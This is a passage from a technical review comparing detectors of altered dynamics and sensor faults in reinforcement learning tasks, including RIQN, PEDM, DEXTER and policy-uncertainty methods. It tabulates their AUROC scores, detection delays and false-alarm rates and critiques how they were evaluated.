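where the norm adds up the absolute differences over all features. A CUSUM with a threshold of 0.01 and a slack of 0.0018 turns the scores into alarms.

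They compared RIQN with two simpler predictors, also in ensembles of five. One is a similar recurrent network that outputs a single value and is trained on squared error. The other is a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. It has no memory, so it receives a window of recent observations.

### Detection of altered dynamics

The table covers the four dynamics changes together, with predictions one step ahead. The delays and false-alarm rates are RIQN's. The last column is one divided by the false-alarm rate, which is the average wait for a false alarm if false alarms came at random at that rate.

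| Environment | AUROC, RIQN | AUROC, deterministic network | AUROC, random forest | Delay (steps) | False alarms (clean steps) | Wait by chance (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 4.2 | 9% | 11 |
| CartPole | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 3.6 | 16% | 6 |
| LunarLander | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 6.7 | 8% | 13 |
| Ant | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 2.6 | 7% | 14 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 2.7 | 10% | 10 |
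| Hopper | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 5.2 | 12% | 8 |
| Walker2D | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 4.4 | 11% | 9 |

RIQN has the highest AUROC of the three methods in every environment, though its lead over the deterministic network is less than 0.01 in Acrobot and HalfCheetah. On sensor faults, its AUROC is between 0.98 and 1.00 in six of the seven environments. Danesh and Fern conclude that altered dynamics are harder to detect than sensor faults.

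Small differences in these numbers deserve little weight. Danesh and Fern also tested RIQN with *mean sampling*, which averages the samples at each step before feeding them back in. When the model predicts only one step ahead, it feeds nothing back in, so by their description the two versions should give the same result, but their AUROCs for altered dynamics differ by up to 0.07, about as much as RIQN's lead in CartPole. Some sensor results are also odd. In Ant, RIQN's average over the four faults is exactly 1.00, although Danesh and Fern report that slow drift was much harder than the other three at this horizon. In Walker2D, RIQN scores 0.74 and the random forest almost 1.00, although RIQN usually scores higher.

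A more serious limitation is that these figures don't show the smallest detectable change, because each one averages over two winds, gravity and components, and over the whole range of sizes. A 1% rise in gravity counts as much as a pole four times as long. An AUROC of 0.83 could therefore mean moderate sensitivity to all changes, or near-perfect detection of large changes and chance-level detection of small ones.

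Danesh and Fern also computed each AUROC within a single altered run, comparing the steps after onset with the steps before it. If RIQN's scores tend to rise or fall during a normal episode, for example because its memory is empty at the start, that trend affects the AUROC. They could have used their 10,000 nominal runs to compare altered and normal steps at the same point in an episode.

### How fast the alarms really are

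RIQN detects changes sooner than random alarms would in all seven environments, so its alarms do carry information. Random alarms would take 5.5 times as long in Ant, but only 1.6 times as long in Hopper. If alarms on different steps were independent, Hopper's delay of 5.2 steps would correspond to an alarm on about 19% of changed steps, compared with 12% of clean ones, so a single alarm there is weak evidence of a change.

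The two simpler predictors do worse. In CartPole, the deterministic network takes 7.8 steps on average to detect a change and raises a false alarm on one in five clean steps. Random alarms at that rate would come sooner, after 5 steps on average. The random forest is slower than chance in six of the seven environments.

A delay can exceed the wait expected by chance because false alarms tend to cluster. The same number of false alarms then falls into fewer bursts with longer quiet stretches between them, and a change is likely to start in one of those stretches. Clustering also means RIQN's advantage over chance may be larger than the table suggests. The fair comparison would measure the wait for the next false alarm from random steps of clean runs, but Danesh and Fern report only the overall share of clean steps with false alarms.

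The approximation used for the corrected delays on the cart gives a rough estimate of how long RIQN would take with a tolerable number of false alarms. Hopper's delay and false-alarm rate correspond to evidence of about 0.04 per step, and an ideal test with that much evidence would need about 130 steps at one false alarm per 10,000 steps. For Ant, the evidence is about 0.6 per step and the delay would be about 13 steps. These estimates assume independent Gaussian scores, and the approximation is crude for delays of a few steps. Even so, RIQN probably can't respond within seven steps at a tolerable false-alarm rate.

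Danesh and Fern say the false-alarm rates are too high for practical use and need to improve by orders of magnitude. The alarm rule is responsible for some of the false alarms. On Ant's sensor faults, where the AUROC is 1.00, a suitable threshold in each run would separate the changed steps from the clean ones almost perfectly, but the CUSUM took 4.6 steps to detect the faults and gave false alarms on 11% of clean steps. A stricter rule can make detection much slower. In tests by Mittag and colleagues, PEDM took 272 steps on average with its threshold set at the highest score on held-out clean data.

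### Memory, ensemble size and horizon

Danesh and Fern tested the value of memory by replacing RIQN's recurrent cells with a window of past observations. The AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.78 in Acrobot and from 0.87 to 0.80 in Ant. With predictions ten steps ahead, it fell from 0.84 to 0.79 in Acrobot and from 0.85 to 0.75 in Ant.

These figures include the sensor faults, where memory is clearly useful because past readings help reveal that a present one is wrong. The case for memory is weaker for changes in dynamics, because the past adds nothing to the prediction if the observation contains the full state and the policy always responds to it in the same way. On the dynamics changes alone, the random forest, which has no memory, has a higher AUROC than the deterministic recurrent network in five of the seven environments.

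Using five models instead of one raised the AUROC in every environment, by 0.03 in CartPole and by 0.07 or slightly more in Acrobot and Walker2D. Danesh and Fern attribute the gain to the ensemble's handling of epistemic uncertainty. Part of it may instead come from averaging more samples, which makes the score less noisy. At the default of eight samples per model, the single model's score uses 8 samples and the ensemble's uses 40. In their test of sample size, four samples per model did worse than eight, though 32 or 128 did no better. Testing a single model with 40 samples would have settled the question.

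Longer forecasts helped only with slow sensor drift. For altered dynamics, predictions one step ahead worked slightly better than predictions 10 or 20 steps ahead, and the longer horizons added roughly their own length to the detection delay without reducing false alarms. A policy that balances a pole pushes the illustrative cart left and right in turn, so the shortfalls in motion caused by extra mass largely cancel over several steps, while the model's own errors keep growing. The shortfalls would add up if every push went the same way.

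### Environments with randomness of their own

The tasks above are largely deterministic once a run has begun. Chobanov's master's thesis, *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), argues that RIQN's score may fail where the nominal dynamics are random. If several next states are possible, only one occurs, and every sample that predicted a different one adds to the distance even though the forecast was correct.

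Suppose a feature moves to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and RIQN has learned this perfectly, so half its samples fall on each value. Whichever value occurs, half the samples are at distance 0 and half at distance 2, and the score is 1. Now suppose a fault sends the feature to 0.5, which never happens in the nominal environment. The distances are 0.5 and 1.5, and the score is again 1. Even with a perfect network, clean steps can score so high that an impossible observation scores no higher. A score based on the predicted probability of the observation would not have this flaw.

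Chobanov argues for this criticism but does not test RIQN. The thesis proposes a different detector, which takes a short stretch of observations, blanks out most of them and has a network fill them in. The few observations left visible show how random events turned out, so the network does not have to guess them. The detector flags the stretch if the reconstruction error falls in a range that is rare on clean data. Chobanov tried it in a grid world where each move had a 10% to 40% chance of going in the opposite direction, and it classified 99% of the normal stretches as normal.

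The thesis also varies the size of the change, which the RIQN results do not take into account. In MountainCar, a control task in which a car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley, Chobanov changed the engine's force and added noise to the observed position. The detector works on stretches of 32 observations and is scored by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged stretches that were altered) and recall (the share of altered stretches that were flagged). With a noise standard deviation of up to 0.01, F1 was about 0.97 when the force fell by more than 25% and about 0.85 when it rose by more than 25%. F1 was lower for smaller changes, and at a noise level of 0.05 it never rose much above 0.4 for a weakened engine. One push changes the car's speed by only 0.001, so the detector needs many steps to find the effect in such noise. The thesis does not report how long detection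 took after a change.

In CartPole, F1 was above 0.97 at the two lowest noise levels when the pole was 40% longer than normal. A shorter pole mostly went undetected until it was down to a fifth of its normal length. Changes in gravity mostly went undetected at every strength from almost zero to three times normal. Chobanov suggests this was because gravity had too little effect on the agent's performance.

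Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, tested RIQN further from its original settings, on grid mazes, Atari games and the DeepMind Control robots. They trained it on a million nominal transitions with the recommended settings, and also adjusted the threshold and slack of its CUSUM to improve its results. They object that suitable values vary between environments and depend on the expected size of the shift, which nobody knows for an unforeseen fault. Their own detector avoids a tuned threshold by comparing a world model's internal predictions with and without the latest image, and they report that it does better than RIQN. Their examples of changes include invisible cars and newly added lava, so the comparison gives little evidence about detecting changes in mass or motor strength.

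### Uncertainty in the policy and value networks

An approach that needs less computation measures the uncertainty of the agent's own networks, without using a dynamics model. A value network estimates future return, and a policy network outputs the action. If several versions of a network give different outputs for the same state, the state is probably unfamiliar.

Such a score depends only on the current observation, so, like ensemble disagreement, it can detect the change only after the change has put the robot in unfamiliar states.

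Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro tested this approach on CartPole and on Pendulum, another classic control task. To get several outputs per state, they used an ensemble, *dropout* (which switches off random units of one network) and *DropConnect* (which sets random weights to zero). The smallest changes in their benchmark halve or double a physical parameter, and the largest multiply it by 10 or 20. They evaluated the detectors only on altered versions of the tasks in which the trained agent failed.

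Even so, the results are modest. The ensemble's best AUROC is 0.993, for a CartPole pole four times as long, but the mean over five trials is 0.88. The mean is 0.77 for ten times normal gravity. In Pendulum, where the changes are at least fivefold, no reported mean exceeds 0.69. RIQN's figures include gravity changes of a few percent and are not much lower than the CartPole means. However, the two studies compute the AUROC on different comparisons.

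Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022), in *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*, used MuJoCo instead and also altered friction. They trained agents on HalfCheetah, Ant, Walker2d and Swimmer with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm. The altered versions combine random changes to gravity (0.5 to 4 m/s² instead of about 9.8), the friction coefficient (0.1 to 50), wind, and the size of body parts (1.5 to 2.5 times normal). Because a single version can contain several of these changes, the results do not isolate the effect of friction.

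| Spread of value estimates, AUROC | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker2d | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masksembles | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Dropout | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| DropConnect | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Ensemble | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Masksembles, the method that Bykovets and colleagues favour, uses a fixed set of overlapping parts of one network as its versions. It is the only method with an AUROC above 0.7 on all four robots, but the changes are huge, and 0.76 on a robot in less than half of normal gravity is not impressive. Several entries are below 0.5, which means those networks disagreed less in the altered physics than in the normal one. Bykovets and colleagues call this particularly dangerous because the agent is then most confident when its confidence is least justified. They discount the ensemble's 0.97 on Walker2d because its policy had collapsed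 and produced almost no variation in the clean data.

*Detecting Environment Changes via Quantile Spread in Quantile Regression Deep-Q Networks*, a bachelor's thesis by Stan (2025), uses quantiles in a method that is easy to confuse with RIQN. Its network predicts quantiles of the return, and the score is the distance between the predicted 25th and 75th percentiles, calculated without using any observed value. Stan trained one agent on CartPole and, for each pole length, averaged the spread over the second half of 100 episodes.

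| Pole length (0.5 is normal) | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean spread | 0.599 | 0.186 | 0.185 | 0.185 | 2.180 | 2.637 | 2.195 | 1.449 | 1.034 |

Making the pole 10% longer or shorter barely changes the spread, but doubling its length multiplies the spread by almost twelve. The smallest lengthening that this agent's spread reveals is therefore between 10% and 100%. The spread falls again beyond four times the normal length, so it does not measure the size of the change. It is also an average over 100 episodes, reported without a false-alarm rate or a detection delay.

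## 2023: ensembles that predict the effect of each action

The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) of Haider and colleagues uses both the agent's action and its outcome. Stan's quantile spread does not use the outcome, while RIQN compares its predictions with the outcome but does not use the action. Nasvytis and colleagues called PEDM the state of the art in 2024, and so did *DEEDEE* (2025), which proposes a detector that needs less computation. On four MuJoCo tasks, PEDM's AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.96 for severe changes, but it did little better than guessing for 1% changes.

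### How PEDM scores a transition

PEDM consists of five neural networks, as many as Alegre and colleagues used in their CUSUM. Each network receives the state and the commanded action, and predicts a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ for every feature of the next state. If the feature's next value turns out to be $s$, the training loss is the negative log-likelihood, which apart from a constant is

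$$\frac{(s-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac12\log\sigma^2 .$$

A larger variance makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The loss is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals the network's average squared error in similar situations.

The five networks start from different weights, and each trains on its own resample of the nominal transitions, which Haider and colleagues draw at random with replacement. If a resample is as large as the original data, about 37% of the transitions never appear in it. The networks therefore learn slightly different functions, especially where data are scarce.

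At each step, the detector works as follows:

1. All five networks receive the current state and action.
2. The detector draws 200 samples of the next state from each network's prediction, 1,000 in total.
3. For each sample, it squares the difference from the observed next state and averages over the features.
4. The smallest of the 1,000 results is the score.

Taking the minimum prevents uncertain predictions from raising the score on clean steps. The expected squared error of a random sample is $(s-\mu)^2 + \sigma^2$, so averaging over the samples would add the predicted variance to the score. A made-up case with one feature and five samples shows the effect.

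| Step | Sampled speeds | Observed speed | Mean squared error | Smallest squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, confident prediction | 0.90, 0.97, 1.01, 1.08, 1.14 | 1.00 | 0.0074 | 0.0001 |
| Clean, uncertain prediction | 0.60, 0.80, 1.02, 1.20, 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.0801 | 0.0004 |
| Changed, confident prediction | 0.90, 0.97, 1.01, 1.08, 1.14 | 1.20 | 0.0394 | 0.0036 |

The changed step scores nine times as high as the uncertain clean step with the minimum, but only half as high with the mean. Haider and colleagues tried the minimum, mean, median and maximum, and report that the minimum worked best in all their scenarios.

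With enough samples, however, one will land close to almost any observation, so steps with changed dynamics will also score near zero. Haider and colleagues mention this possible problem but did not see it with 200 samples per network. Having more features helps, because a sample must match all of them at once. The rule would fail on the illustrative cart, where velocity is the only feature. Adding 10% to the mass shifts the velocity by 0.36 standard deviations, and 1,000 samples cover that range so densely that one nearly always falls close to the observed velocity.

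The minimum would also solve the problem that Chobanov found in RIQN's score if PEDM's networks could predict two separate outcomes. In the example of a feature that moves to +1 or −1, samples at only those values would give a smallest distance of 0 for either normal outcome and 0.5 for the impossible value of 0.5. But each of PEDM's networks predicts a single Gaussian. It would learn a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so some of the 1,000 samples would fall close to 0.5. PEDM therefore suits tasks in which the normal outcome varies around one value, as it does in most simulated robots.

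### The tasks and the changes

Haider and colleagues tested PEDM on CartPole, HalfCheetah, and two tasks with a robot arm, Pusher and Reacher. The policies were trained with TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. The tasks differ somewhat from the Gymnasium versions. For example, CartPole has a continuous action instead of two fixed pushes, and Haider and colleagues list 23 state features for HalfCheetah instead of 17.

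The policy ran for 50 nominal episodes per task, and the prediction models trained on 45 of them. These 45 episodes contain 45,000 transitions for HalfCheetah, 9,000 for CartPole, and 6,750 each for Pusher and Reacher. In each test episode, the change starts at a random step and lasts to the end. The AUROC compares the steps after onset with those before it, using 100 episodes for each type of change.

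The changes are the five described at the start: one to body mass, three to the action and an outside force. "Minor" changes alter the original values by 1%, and "severe" ones by up to 100%. The outside force is weak in the minor case and strong in the severe one. Haider and colleagues chose the severe values separately for each task, so that they visibly affected the policy without making it fail entirely. "Severe" can therefore mean quite different percentages in different tasks. The individual values are listed in an online supplement, not in the article itself.

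### Severe changes and the value of the action

Haider and colleagues compared PEDM with several simpler detectors. Three estimate how common a state is in the nominal data, using a single Gaussian, a mixture of Gaussians, or an isolation forest. An isolation forest scores a point by how few random splits separate it from the rest. KNN measures the distance to the nearest nominal data points. LSTM is a recurrent network that predicts the next state. The variants KNN+ and LSTM+ also receive the action. RIQN's score in this test is its mean absolute prediction error.

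| AUROC, severe changes | Receives action | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | no | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Gaussian mixture | no | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Isolation forest | no | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| KNN | no | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| KNN+ | yes | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| LSTM | no | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| LSTM+ | yes | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
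| RIQN | no | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| PEDM | yes | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

PEDM's lead is largest on CartPole, where the changes reduced the policy's return by only 2%. On HalfCheetah the return fell by 15%, and KNN did about as well as PEDM even though it uses neither a dynamics model nor the action. A likely reason is that the altered robot moves differently enough for its states alone to look unusual. In CartPole the policy corrects the disturbance, so the pole stays in familiar positions.

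Suppose an actuator offset adds a constant push of 2 N to the right to the illustrative 1 kg cart. To hold the cart still, the policy has to command 2 N to the left, and the cart rests slightly to the right of its usual position. A density method gives this state a low anomaly score because the cart is often near there. PEDM receives the command and predicts that the cart will gain 0.04 m/s to the left on each step, but the cart stays still, so every prediction is wrong by that amount. A predictor that receives only states could in principle detect the fault, because without the offset the same command would move the cart back, but it would need to have learned precisely how the command depends on a small displacement.

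However, having the action as an input explains only part of PEDM's lead. Adding the action to KNN raised the AUROC by 0.16 on CartPole but changed it by 0.02 or less on the other tasks. Adding it to the LSTM raised the AUROC by 0.09 on CartPole and Pusher and by 0.02 on Reacher, with no gain on HalfCheetah. LSTM+ has both the action and a memory, yet it scores 0.09 to 0.33 below PEDM. The remaining difference could come from the ensemble, the Gaussian outputs, the minimum rule, or the small training set, if the recurrent network needs more than 45 episodes to learn well.

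Later evidence also suggests that the action often adds little. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a detector called ACTI with and without the action. ACTI combines a network that predicts the next state with one that predicts the previous state. On average over six environments, including the action raised the matched-time AUROC by 0.010 and shortened the delay by about six steps. Mittag and colleagues attribute the small gain to their policies, which respond to a given state in almost the same way every time, so the action can mostly be predicted from the state. The choice of faults may also matter. Three of the four corrupt the recorded observations and only the stuck actuator affects the robot's motion, so the test includes few cases in which a policy works against a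 constant disturbance.

### Scores below 0.5 on changes of 1%

With changes of 1%, no detector did well.

| AUROC, minor changes | Receives action | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | no | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Gaussian mixture | no | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Isolation forest | no | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| KNN | no | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
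| KNN+ | yes | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| LSTM | no | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| LSTM+ | yes | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| RIQN | no | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| PEDM | yes | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

The return stayed within 1% of normal, and Haider and colleagues consider it acceptable in most circumstances to miss such changes.

The very low values on CartPole and Pusher come from the high scores of the opening movement, whose states are rare in the nominal data. The opening is short but makes up a large share of the clean steps. If it takes 20 steps of a 150-step episode and the onset is equally likely at any step, about a quarter of all clean steps belong to the opening. Suppose these steps score higher than any later step and the change itself has no effect on the score. A changed step then scores below every opening step and, on average, above half of the other clean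 steps, which gives an AUROC of about 0.38. A longer opening, or scores that keep falling after it, would lower the value further.

PEDM avoids most of this problem because it can predict the opening movement even if the states are uncommon. Haider and colleagues describe its error as slightly higher at the start and very stable afterwards. Mittag and colleagues later found that PEDM's score drifts enough to distinguish late steps from early ones in episodes without any fault. The drift probably had little effect in the 2023 tasks. The minor tests use a 1% change, which is close to no change, so they serve as a rough control, and PEDM's AUROC on them stayed within 0.08 of 0.5. Because these tests are so close to a control, its 0.58 on Pusher is weak evidence that it can detect a 1% change.

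### Scoring rules, ensembles and thresholds

Haider and colleagues also tried three other ways to turn the networks' predictions into a score. The first uses the probability density that the networks assign to the observed state. The second uses the probability of an observation at least as extreme as the actual one. The third, the variance rule, measures the spread of all 1,000 samples without using the observation.

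| AUROC, severe changes | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State features | 5 | 23 | 20 | 17 |
| Variance of the samples | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Density of the observation | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Probability of a more extreme observation | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Smallest sample error | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The variance rule combines ensemble disagreement with the noise that each network predicts. On CartPole and Reacher, it is no better than guessing. Haider and colleagues suspect that the networks often make similar, overconfident and wrong predictions when the dynamics have changed. Like ensemble disagreement, the variance can grow only after the fault has taken the robot to unfamiliar states, which fits the rule's better results on HalfCheetah and Pusher.

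In the 2026 comparison, ensemble disagreement did much better, with a matched-time AUROC of 0.864 averaged over the six environments. The faults are probably the main reason, because corrupted observations go straight into the networks as input and can cause disagreement at once. The result therefore doesn't show that disagreement would reveal a change in mass.

The density rule trails the smallest sample error by the most on the tasks with the most features. The gap in AUROC is 0.01 on CartPole, 0.02 on Reacher, 0.04 on Pusher and 0.09 on HalfCheetah. Haider and colleagues point out that in high dimensions even normal observations have a very low density, and that tiny errors can distort the estimate completely. The sensitivity to tiny errors is a better explanation, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and a low density on every clean step would not by itself reduce it.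 Suppose a network predicts one feature with a standard deviation of 0.001 and misses by 0.005. This adds 12.5 to the negative log-density. A fault that shifts another feature by 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05, adds only 2. In squared error, the fault counts 400 times as much as the tiny miss. The sample error has the opposite weakness, since a small but consistent fault in a very predictable feature hardly affects it.

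*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) raises a different objection, that a detector of altered transitions cannot identify an unfamiliar state as the cause of a problem. PEDM may well raise an alarm in an unfamiliar state, because its networks predict badly where they have no data, but the score would look the same as after a change in physics. An operator could also check the variance across the networks' predictions. A large error with low variance suggests that the physics changed but does not prove it, because the networks can also make similar wrong predictions in an unfamiliar state.

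Haider and colleagues compared a single network with an ensemble, each with and without Gaussian outputs. They report that accounting for uncertainty was important and that the ensemble with Gaussian outputs worked best, but the published comparison covers only one case, HalfCheetah with an outside force. In the broader 2026 tests, PEDM had only a small advantage, with an average AUROC of 0.917 compared with 0.911 for a single network without Gaussian outputs. PEDM led by 0.014 to 0.023 on the three MuJoCo robots (HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid), but the single network did as well or better on LunarLander, Acrobot and the video game Breakout. PEDM also took about 350 times as long to score a transition. Most of its ability to detect faults therefore seems to come from comparing a prediction with the outcome, which a single network can also do.

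Setting a threshold was harder than one would expect from the AUROC. With the threshold at the highest score on the held-back data, F1 on the severe changes was 0.92 for CartPole, 0.82 for Reacher, 0.75 for Pusher and 0.60 for HalfCheetah. About half of all test steps were changed, so a detector that flagged every step would score about 0.67, higher than PEDM did on HalfCheetah. If PEDM raised almost no false alarms at this threshold, its F1 of 0.60 means that it flagged about 43% of the changed steps in HalfCheetah. Raising the threshold to 1.5 times the maximum lowered F1 on every task.

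Using the mean held-back score instead raised HalfCheetah's F1 to 0.83 but lowered CartPole's to 0.62. Haider and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of held-back data, 5,000 steps for HalfCheetah and 750 to 1,000 for the other tasks. They call their thresholds only a first step.

### The comparison with RIQN

In the severe tests, RIQN's AUROC was between 0.42 and 0.67, far below PEDM's. For several reasons, these scores may not reflect what RIQN can do.

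Haider and colleagues state that they could not reproduce the results that Danesh and Fern had published for RIQN. Danesh and Fern found RIQN better than a deterministic recurrent network in all seven of their environments when the dynamics changed. In the 2023 tests, however, the plain LSTM matched RIQN on CartPole and beat it by 0.09 to 0.17 on the other three tasks. Training data may have contributed to this difference, since Danesh and Fern recorded 10,000 nominal runs per environment, over 200 times as many as the 45 episodes available for training in 2023. RIQN's low scores could therefore come from a faulty reimplementation or too little data, as well as from the missing action.

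The second comparison uses the 2021 benchmark, in which four of the eight changes alter the dynamics and the other four are sensor faults. Haider and colleagues nevertheless describe its altered states as made "solely by adding observational noise", and Nasvytis and colleagues later described it in similar terms. Haider and colleagues tested PEDM only on the sensor faults, so their paper does not compare it with RIQN on the altered dynamics, where RIQN had scored between 0.78 and 0.87.

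They copied RIQN's scores for the sensor faults from Danesh and Fern's paper, but the scores do not match the averages in that paper's results table.

| AUROC, sensor faults | PEDM | RIQN, as Haider and colleagues quote it | RIQN, in Danesh and Fern's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| CartPole | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| LunarLander | 0.87 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Ant | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
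| HalfCheetah | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Walker2D | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

The quoted numbers may come from another version of the paper. By those numbers, PEDM wins in three environments and loses in four, and Haider and colleagues call the methods comparable. By the numbers in the last column, PEDM wins only in Walker2D, ties in Acrobot and loses in the other five.

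Neither column is conclusive, because the two groups evidently did not apply the same faults. Their nominal returns for HalfCheetah are almost identical, 2,821 in 2021 and 2,824 in 2023, but slow sensor drift cut the return to 2,002 in Danesh and Fern's runs and only to 2,807 in the 2023 runs. PEDM's AUROC for that fault was 0.65, probably more because the drift was weak than because of the detector. On LunarLander, sensor noise lowered the return from 214 to 186 in 2021, and from 222 to −129 in 2023. PEDM's AUROC for the 2023 noise was 1.00, but noise that strong is easy to detect.

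The 2026 comparison doesn't resolve the question either, because RIQN is not among its fifteen detectors. There is therefore stronger evidence that PEDM outperforms density methods than that it outperforms recurrent quantile networks. A fair test would give PEDM and RIQN the same amount of data and the same altered dynamics, and would include a version of RIQN that receives the action.

### Between 1% and severe

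Haider and colleagues tested most changes only at the two extremes, so detection could begin almost anywhere between them. Their results resemble those for the illustrative cart, where an unsigned error gave an AUROC of 0.50 for 1% extra mass, 0.52 for 10% and 0.86 for 100%. If PEDM's sensitivity grew the same way, it would miss most moderate changes on single steps. But the two published points would also fit a detector that reaches an AUROC of 0.90 at a change of 5%.

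The averages also combine five types of change, none of which alters friction, so they don't show how well PEDM detects each type. If the five types count equally, the lowest possible AUROC for severe mass changes can be calculated by assuming that PEDM scored a perfect 1 on the other four. This lower limit is 0.80 for CartPole, 0.65 for HalfCheetah, 0.50 for Reacher and 0.25 for Pusher. PEDM could therefore have failed to detect severe mass changes on the two robot arms, Reacher and Pusher, and still have achieved the published averages.

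The failure to detect a 1% change may also be due to how well the networks fit the dynamics. They learned CartPole from 9,000 transitions, and nobody has shown that a 1% change would still go undetected with a hundred times as many.

In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System*, Gardille and Ahmad (2023) used the driving simulator CARLA, where an agent had to brake for an obstacle and chose between braking and accelerating every 0.1 seconds. They made the car accelerate 10% more strongly than in training. This change in actuator gain was enough to cause occasional collisions.

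Their detector predicts the next state from the current state and action, and keeps the sign of the error. It then averages the errors $D$ over the last $T$ steps and calculates a t-statistic,

$$\tau = \frac{\bar D}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt{T}} ,$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors. On clean data the errors should average zero. A stronger engine pushes them in one direction, and $\tau$ grows with the square root of the number of steps. Because some situations are harder to predict than others, a second network estimates the standard deviation from the state and action. According to Gardille and Ahmad, this made the test more sensitive to subtle changes. The car also responds to the accelerator with a delay, so they had to include past speeds, distances and actions in the state. PEDM, which has no memory, would need the same addition for a motor with such a lag.

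The AUROC for the stronger engine was 0.82. In a second experiment, rain at sunset caused the agent's vision network to overestimate the distance to the obstacle, and the AUROC was 0.93. This fits the pattern that faults in the observations are easier to detect than faults in the dynamics.

Gardille and Ahmad consider the test significant after more than 50 samples. If successive errors are independent, that corresponds to a shift of roughly 0.3 standard deviations per step, close to the 0.36 that 10% extra mass produces on the illustrative cart. At 0.1 seconds per step, 50 samples take five seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 70 metres. The two-page paper covers a single driving scenario and reports no measured false-alarm rate.

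## 2024 and 2025: from one-step scores to alarms over many steps

Gardille and Ahmad's test needed more than 50 consecutive prediction errors to establish that a car's engine had become 10% stronger. In 2024, Nasvytis and colleagues argued that this is a general problem with one-step scores. Dust on a camera lens or a damaged joint disturbs many steps in a related way, but may disturb each one too slightly for any single prediction error to stand out. They proposed a detector, DEXTER, which scores the pattern of the last ten observations, and a CUSUM alarm that adds up the scores from either DEXTER or PEDM. With this alarm, PEDM took an average of 2.9 steps to detect a severe change in mass on CartPole, but 151 to detect a minor one.

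### A change that leaves the errors the same size

The simplest demonstration involves no robot. The observation is a single random number at each step. Before onset the numbers are independent. After onset, each one depends on the one before it,

$$Y_t = \phi\, Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t ,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh noise and $\phi$ sets the strength of the link. In a second version, each number depends on the one two steps earlier. Nasvytis and colleagues keep the overall size of the noise constant, so only the link is new.

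A model trained on independent numbers can do no better than predict their average, zero, so its error is the observed number. Because the linked numbers spread as widely as the independent ones, the errors are as large after onset as before it, and adding them up does not help detect the change. PEDM's AUROC was 0.51 for the one-step link and 0.50 for the two-step link. With the CUSUM, its mean delay was 200 steps, the value that stands for a miss. DEXTER's AUROC was 0.89 and 0.83, with delays of 20 and 28 steps.

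The weakness here is in the score, not the model. If the detector kept the sign of each error, it could multiply each error by the next. These products average zero for independent noise and $\phi$ times the variance for errors with the one-step link, so a CUSUM over them would detect the change.

Extra mass is also easier to detect than linked noise. On the illustrative cart, extra mass slightly raises even the average unsigned error, so a sum of one-step errors can in principle detect it. PEDM's failure on linked noise is therefore weak evidence that it would miss a change in mass.

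Nasvytis and colleagues also object that earlier detectors classify each step without using the scores from previous steps. This is true of PEDM as Haider and colleagues used it, but RIQN already used a cumulative sum (CUSUM) test in 2021.

### DEXTER and its alarm

DEXTER has no dynamics model and does not receive the action. It works as follows:

1. Cut the nominal runs into windows of ten steps.
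2. For each state feature, calculate a large set of statistics from each window, such as the median, the number of peaks, the autocorrelations and the frequency spectrum. According to *DEEDEE*, there are 794 of them.
3. Fit a separate isolation forest to the statistics of each state feature.
4. In use, calculate the same statistics from the last ten observations, and average the forests' scores.

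Each forest in DEXTER receives only one feature, so none can represent that a push produced too little speed for its strength. DEXTER can therefore detect a fault only if it alters how at least one feature changes over time. If the fault affects only one of many features, averaging over all the forests dilutes the effect. Detection also lags because the window still contains some clean observations during the first nine steps after the fault begins.

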